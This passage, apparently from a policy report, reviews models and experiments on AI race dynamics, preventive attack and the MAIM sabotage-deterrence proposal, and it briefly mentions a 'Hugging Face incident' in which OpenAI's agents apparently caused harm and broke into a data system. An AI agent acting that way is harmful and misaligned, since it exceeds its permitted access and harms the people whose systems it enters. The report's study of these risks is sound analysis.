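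When the firms are pacing, the laggard still develops at full speed until it catches up. This adds no danger, because the laggard only reaches levels that the leader has already reached and that safety knowledge covers. But the leader loses its advantage, which matters more if it was far ahead. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's example with a risk of 0.9 and gives payoffs per unit of the leader's current profit.

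| Gap at the start | Leader paces, and both pace after the laggard catches up | Leader races forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

Racing becomes the better choice at a gap of about 0.29. But the leader prefers racing even when the gap is small if it expects the laggard to keep racing after catching up. At a gap of 0.1, pacing would then be worth only 0.340.

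The models give different results because they differ in what a lead is worth. In the first two, only coming first matters, so the leader can let the gap shrink as long as it still wins. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish, and a lead brings in profit for as long as it lasts. AI companies are closer to this case, since they earn most of their revenue from recent AI systems, while a contest between countries for a decisive advantage is closer to the first two models.

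The models also differ in where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard cannot overtake by cutting corners, so a leader that slows down in time removes the danger until the laggard catches up. In Subversion, all the danger comes from the laggard's carelessness. Real developers fall between the two models, because they learn from one another's safety research but choose their own safeguards.

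A leader whose AI is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle will keep racing, because a pause would give up profit while its existing AI remained dangerous. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the risk did not depend on how far AI was ahead of safety, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and from 1 to 0.4.

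### When competitors can't see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race is safer when teams don't know each other's capabilities or their own. In their example with two teams and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% if both teams' capabilities are public, but 50% if neither team knows even its own. Teams that know they are almost equally capable take almost no safety precautions, while teams that don't know take moderate ones.

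Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder. In their model, a firm learns about its rival's new AI only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding to hold back can race in secret during the delay and build a lead before its rival responds.

The longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing depends on the risk. Suppose the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge, and delay is measured in units of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With the same profit figures as before, the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 0.61 if the risk is 0.9, and up to 0.20 if it is 0.7. If the risk is below 0.5, they can't sustain pacing at all, and if it is high enough, they can sustain it whatever the delay.

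These conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. They may learn how close the race is, but they can't use that information to respond to a rival's later choices. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can speed up if a rival cheats, so quick detection discourages cheating.

AI companies make many such choices, so quick detection probably matters more for them. Rules that make companies wait longer before releasing a model could preserve the American lead over China, but they would also give each company more time to race in secret. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, as Amodei has proposed, could reduce that problem. Fudenberg and Koh may also understate the danger of secrecy, because in their model AI causes no harm before deployment, whereas OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

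### What people did in a simulated race

These models assume competitors calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, after excluding those who failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or did not finish for other reasons.

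Each participant played the role of a technology company competing with one other. In every round, both chose Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. There were at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Participants earned points in each round:

| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
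|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for one who chose it half the time.

The table compares what players would earn on average in a nine-round race with how often they actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

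| Maximum risk | Participants | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | £1.18 | £0.54 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | £1.18 | £0.14 | 56.4% |

People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would be. The standardised effect size was 0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as small. People's general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

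The payoffs help explain why such a high maximum risk made so little difference. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carried only a 10% risk and raised average earnings from £1.18 to £1.99.

People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group than in the other two groups (effect sizes 0.34 and 0.32). But the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Some of the difference may therefore come from who took part.

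The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. If a tied player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a player one step behind would have a 57% chance, and a player one step ahead would have a 43% chance. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without adjustment for first-round choices.

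The pattern reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Across all situations, position had no clear effect. Positions also weren't assigned at random. Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponent, so a player's position partly reflects how they already tended to behave.

The opponent's behaviour mattered more. Players who had chosen Safe had about 83% higher odds of switching to Unsafe after seeing their opponent choose Unsafe. In the analysis planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more aggressive than others, the increase was about 33% and could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors, and only weak evidence that laggards are more careless.

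The small stakes limit how far the experiment's results apply to companies or states. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5 and could not lose their own money. A government facing a disaster might be far more careful, or it might take far greater risks to avoid being at a rival's mercy. Companies also have boards, lawyers and months to decide. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a loss of control could harm everyone, so the experiment is most relevant to private risks, such as a company releasing an unreliable product to keep up. It doesn't show how often an AI company would cut safety, but it suggests that a large risk to oneself may not be enough to stop a race.

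### How much of the racing comes from rivalry?

Companies might develop AI too fast even if they did not care who came first, because each would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate this problem from rivalry. He modelled three identical companies in the period after AI can automate machine learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field.

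When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%. Gan then removed each cause separately.

| Situation | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 75% |
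| They compete, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 33% |
| They don't compete, but each counts only a third of the danger | 0.33% | 12% |
| They follow a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing rivalry first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. If each company already counts all the danger it creates, removing rivalry eliminates only 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because rivalry and ignoring danger reinforce each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including the chance to beat its rivals.

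The average of the two orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. Gan also assumed a speed at which the companies race and calculated how strong rivalry would have to be to explain it. His figures therefore do not measure how much of today's racing comes from rivalry, but they give good reason to doubt that one company can solve the problem alone. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the rule would bring.

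Gan assumes the companies are identical, so he does not calculate what a leader or a laggard would do. But his formula for who wins the prize suggests that speed helps most in a close race. Gaining a month raises a company's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points when the two companies are level, but by only about 0.9 points, for either company, when one is two years ahead.

Gan also found that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capabilities research immediately. Publishing the research would keep any company from getting ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerned information about who is ahead. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who could use the same publications to catch up.

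### The value of winning and the fear of disaster

In all four models, competitors take fewer risks when getting ahead is worth less. If the prize fell from half of the companies' total value to a quarter, Gan's estimated chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 49%. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of an AI race would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, governments have less reason to race than they may think, but this will slow the race only if governments believe it.

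In these models, a greater fear of disaster also makes competitors more careful. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because a catastrophe would hurt winners and losers alike, the loss cancels out when each competitor compares its options, leaving only the fear that a rival will get there first.

When deciding how much risk to take, a competitor can ignore the loss from a catastrophe only if its choice doesn't change the chance of one. That is nearly true for one of many closely matched companies, since another would soon take the same risk. But the choices of a leader that is far ahead largely determine how dangerous the most advanced AI is, so it has more reason to take the danger seriously, even where slowing down would be expensive.

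## Does a closing gap make a preventive attack more likely?

A government that fears a rival's progress can launch a *preventive attack* to keep the rival from growing stronger, instead of racing it. This differs from a *pre-emptive attack*, in which a state strikes first because it thinks its rival is about to attack.

### Why a declining state might fight

Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which appeared earlier in his work on territory. This problem can also arise when neither side concedes anything but one is growing faster.

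Suppose two states dispute something worth *V*. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* today, but only with a lower probability, *p*′, later. War would cost the declining state *c* and its rival *k*.

- If it fights now, it can expect *pV* − *c*.
- If it waits, the best settlement that its stronger rival would accept gives it *p*′*V* + *k*.

Fighting now is better for the declining state if

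(*p* − *p*′) × *V* > *c* + *k*.

The left side is the expected shift in power, and the right side is what war would cost both states together.

For example, let *V* be 100, and suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 70% to 40%. If war costs each side 10, the state can expect 70 − 10 = 60 by fighting now and at most 40 + 10 = 50 by waiting. A settlement today that gave it between 60 and 80 would be better for both sides than war, but the rival would demand new terms once it was stronger. Fearon points out that a state in this position fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect its rival to attack.

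Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Speed matters because a slow shift gives the rising state time to compensate the declining one. Suppose the rising state can concede 2 a year during the shift. If the shift takes ten years, waiting is worth up to 50 + 20 = 70 to the declining state, which then has no reason to fight. If it takes one year, waiting is worth at most 52, so fighting is better.

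### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American officials knew that the monopoly would end, and some people wanted to use it before it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking at once.

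Some American officials still supported a preventive attack after the Soviet test. In 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, said he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson.

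A preventive war would have been hard to win even while the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs. It had 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, the government's 1950 review of its strategy, reached a similar conclusion and added that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack morally unacceptable.

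A preventive attack would also have been hard to time. Three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. A government that relied on this estimate to attack at the last safe moment would have been years too late. Even a successful attack would only have delayed the Soviet programme unless the United States then occupied or inspected a huge country indefinitely.

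The United States could never regain its nuclear monopoly, but the loss was tolerable because the country still won the Cold War without a nuclear war. That outcome does not prove that the risk was small. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 40 years after 1949, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 67%. But a preventive war would have made mass death certain and might not have removed the risk, so letting the monopoly end was probably not an error.

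### How parity became survivable

A country that catches up with its rival in numbers of weapons still lacks a safe deterrent if the rival can destroy those weapons on the ground. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that bombers at a few known bases might not survive a surprise attack. If a country had 200 bombers and an attacker could destroy 99% of them, only two would be left to retaliate. If the country also had a submarine at sea with 16 missiles, and the attacker could not find it, all 16 would survive, however many missiles the attacker had.

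American submarines carrying nuclear missiles began patrols in 1960, and the Soviet Union had comparable ones by the end of the decade. Both countries also put missiles in hardened underground silos. The Soviet Union matched the United States in long-range missiles around 1970 and had the larger total stockpile by the end of the 1970s, but the United States could still destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation. In Fearon's inequality, secure forces of this kind greatly increase both sides' losses from war. They also shrink the shift in power, since neither side can win a nuclear war by having more weapons. The United States therefore kept most of its margin for error after it lost its numerical lead.

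The dangerous period is before the rising state has such forces. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the next month. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of whether anyone would openly attack a nuclear power's AI data centres.

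### Two opposite fears about AI

In an AI race, the leader fears being overtaken, while the laggard fears that the leader's advantage will become permanent. The state that expects to lose power has the motive to attack, and that may be the laggard even if it is catching up.

| What both states expect | Who loses power | Who has a motive to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard will soon overtake and keep its lead | The leader | The leader |
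| The leader will gain a decisive advantage first | The laggard | The laggard |
| Both will reach similar capabilities at about the same time | Neither loses much | Neither, if both can still retaliate |

A closing gap therefore makes the first situation more likely and the second less likely. A seven-month lead could reassure the laggard if AI changes military power slowly, or terrify it if the leader might be able to disable the laggard's nuclear forces in that time.

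An attack also has to be worth its risks. Suppose a laggard would lose 40 if its rival gained a decisive advantage, the rival's project has a 30% chance of producing one, and sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it. Sabotage then reduces the laggard's expected loss by 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6. A covert cyberattack with an expected loss of 2 would be worthwhile. A missile strike with a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, in which the laggard would lose 1,000, would not be, because that risk alone is an expected loss of 50. Even if the rival's project were certain to succeed and the strike were certain to stop it, the strike would be a mistake, because it would prevent a loss of only 40. These figures are invented, but the two kinds of attack differ enough in risk that covert sabotage is more likely.

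### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, no country would make a bid for AI dominance because it would know that its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

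They think this situation already exists, because a large AI project is easier to damage than to protect. Hackers or blackmailed employees could corrupt a model's training data or weights. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might not notice the sabotage. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would not stop insiders or hackers.

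Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary and want rivals to agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. They advise governments against fortifying the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each could still retaliate. The standoff is meant to buy time for better verification, not to last for decades.

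An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that MAIM requires a state to attack first. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state under MAIM has to act on its own judgement about a project that has not yet produced anything dangerous. A leader that believed its project was safe and defensive would see the sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

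### Can rivals see enough?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) mainly disputes this judgement. Satellites can find large data centres, but chips and buildings reveal little about better algorithms. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model built with much less computing power than its American competitors used. Research also takes place at many companies and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency can confirm it. Espionage might make the problem worse, since a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

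A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose 5 of every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. An intelligence agency identifies 4 of them but also raises the alarm over 10% of the other 95. About 30% of its alarms (4 of 13.5) would be real. If the agency demanded stronger evidence, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the dangerous projects.

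AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. This is most likely if the first attack would leave the victim unable to respond. Sabotaging data centres would not destroy a country's submarines or missiles, so the victim could still retaliate. That reduces the pressure to attack first but makes any mistake more dangerous. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, have raised other objections to MAIM.

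Attackers may also be hard to identify, as they were at first in the Hugging Face incident. If similar agents broke into a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would have to decide whether the break-in was American sabotage or an American accident.

These objections apply more strongly to attacking on suspicion than to inspections. They suggest that MAIM would be safest among states that have already agreed to let each other see most of what they are doing, but those states also have the least need to threaten sabotage.

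### Does racing invite attack?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify an AI race also imply a risk of preventive attack. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. They note that Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which gives China and Russia an obvious reason to worry.

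They think a country could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals do not realise how important superintelligence is. But then the country has no reason to race them.
- It can hide its progress. They consider this unlikely for a project that needs so many chips, so much electricity and so many researchers.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. This requires a close race, which would leave little time for safety.

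In the third situation, a narrow gap makes an attack less likely, though it may also encourage the safety cuts described in the previous section. Tighter security would protect the American lead, but perfect security could make war more likely, because a rival that can keep up by stealing research has less reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do best to hold back together. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does, and illustrate it with these payoffs for one state:

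| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because the example assumes that winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, the chance would have to be more than 50%. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A government that believes it can control superintelligence and use it wisely might well put the value that high.

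Another of their examples shows how much trust would be needed. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if inspections could lower the chance of a secret Chinese project to below 10%. If building superintelligence also carried an 8% risk of an equally terrible war, the total risk of building would be about 17%, and inspections would only need to lower the chance of a secret project to below that level.

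Katzke and Futerman argue that people who believe superintelligence would be decisive should expect others to react, but they do not claim that it would be decisive. They also think a rival might expect a limited attack to stay limited. The history of the nuclear monopoly makes this less convincing, because the United States did not attack even when the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to retaliate with.

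### When would an early lead last?

A laggard's fear is reasonable only if an early lead can become permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models whether this can happen between two economies, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, computing hardware and, in some versions, other capital.

In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful. The follower copies the leader, which closes the gap in quality at a rate of *a* a year and the gap in use at a rate of *b*. But using AI widely helps the leader improve it, with strength *β*, and better AI leads to wider use, with strength *ρ*. The lead grows by itself if

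*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *b*.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, for example, the lead grows when *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2. It also grows if better AI directly speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying. When hardware is scarce, a leader can still widen its lead by using its extra income to buy more.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage lasted between 3 and 24 months and then faded. These are the results when investment responds quickly to higher productivity:

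| Length of the initial advantage | Simulations in which the gap tends to close | Simulations in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% |

A longer lead made extreme outcomes more common but had almost no effect on whether the gap tended to close. Whether the gap closed depended on how strongly the leader's gains reinforced one another, so a three-month lead could be more durable than a two-year one.

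The percentages depend heavily on the ranges, so they are not forecasts. In about 62% of the range for the growth of the quality gap, better AI speeds up its own improvement. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had values in that part of the range. By rough calculation, 78% of simulations with this kind of self-improvement reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% of those without it. The main uncertainty is therefore whether better AI speeds up its own improvement, which is also what divides people who expect a decisive advantage from those who do not.

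Sytsma then tested what would happen if the follower responded once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response combined limits on the leader's chip access, supply chains and expansion. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improvement, but in only 12% of cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%.

These results give a worried laggard a reason to act early, when it has the least evidence about which kind of race it is in. They also offer some reassurance, because even with self-improvement the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which would leave time for the kind of bargaining and compensation Powell describes. But the model leaves out wars, alliances and loss of control, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. A leader might also gain a decisive military advantage long before its economy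 was a hundred times larger than the laggard's.

### What happens in simulation games

The only direct observations of how people behave near the end of such a race come from games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of "Intelligence Rising" played between 2020 and 2024. Teams usually represented the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies from both countries. They chose policies and research projects, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator decided the results, often by rolling dice. The race ended with AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

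In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching that point. The attacks included cyber operations and military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Players who were behind tended to feel justified in attacking because no agreement would protect their country's independence if the other side won. In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered teams the chance to delay their most powerful AI for safety, and no team took it.

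Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report the number of attacks, so Katzke and Futerman go beyond the evidence when they write that the games "regularly" produced direct military conflict. The facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to. These players made the discussions better informed, but they may have arrived expecting a dangerous race.

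The rules probably encouraged attacks too. Players knew that the game was about to end, so they would not suffer the effects of retaliation, and the rules made the final technology enormously powerful. Real developers have been more cautious than the players in one respect, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back new models. But those models were much weaker than the AI at the end of the game, and delaying them did not risk a country's independence.

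Games like these are therefore poor evidence about how likely an attack is, but they are useful for finding out how one could begin and what might prevent it. The facilitators came to believe that the best outcomes often require the United States and China to guarantee each other's independence before either completes the most powerful AI. They also recognised that nobody has found a reliable way to hold the winner to its promise, which is the problem Fearon described.
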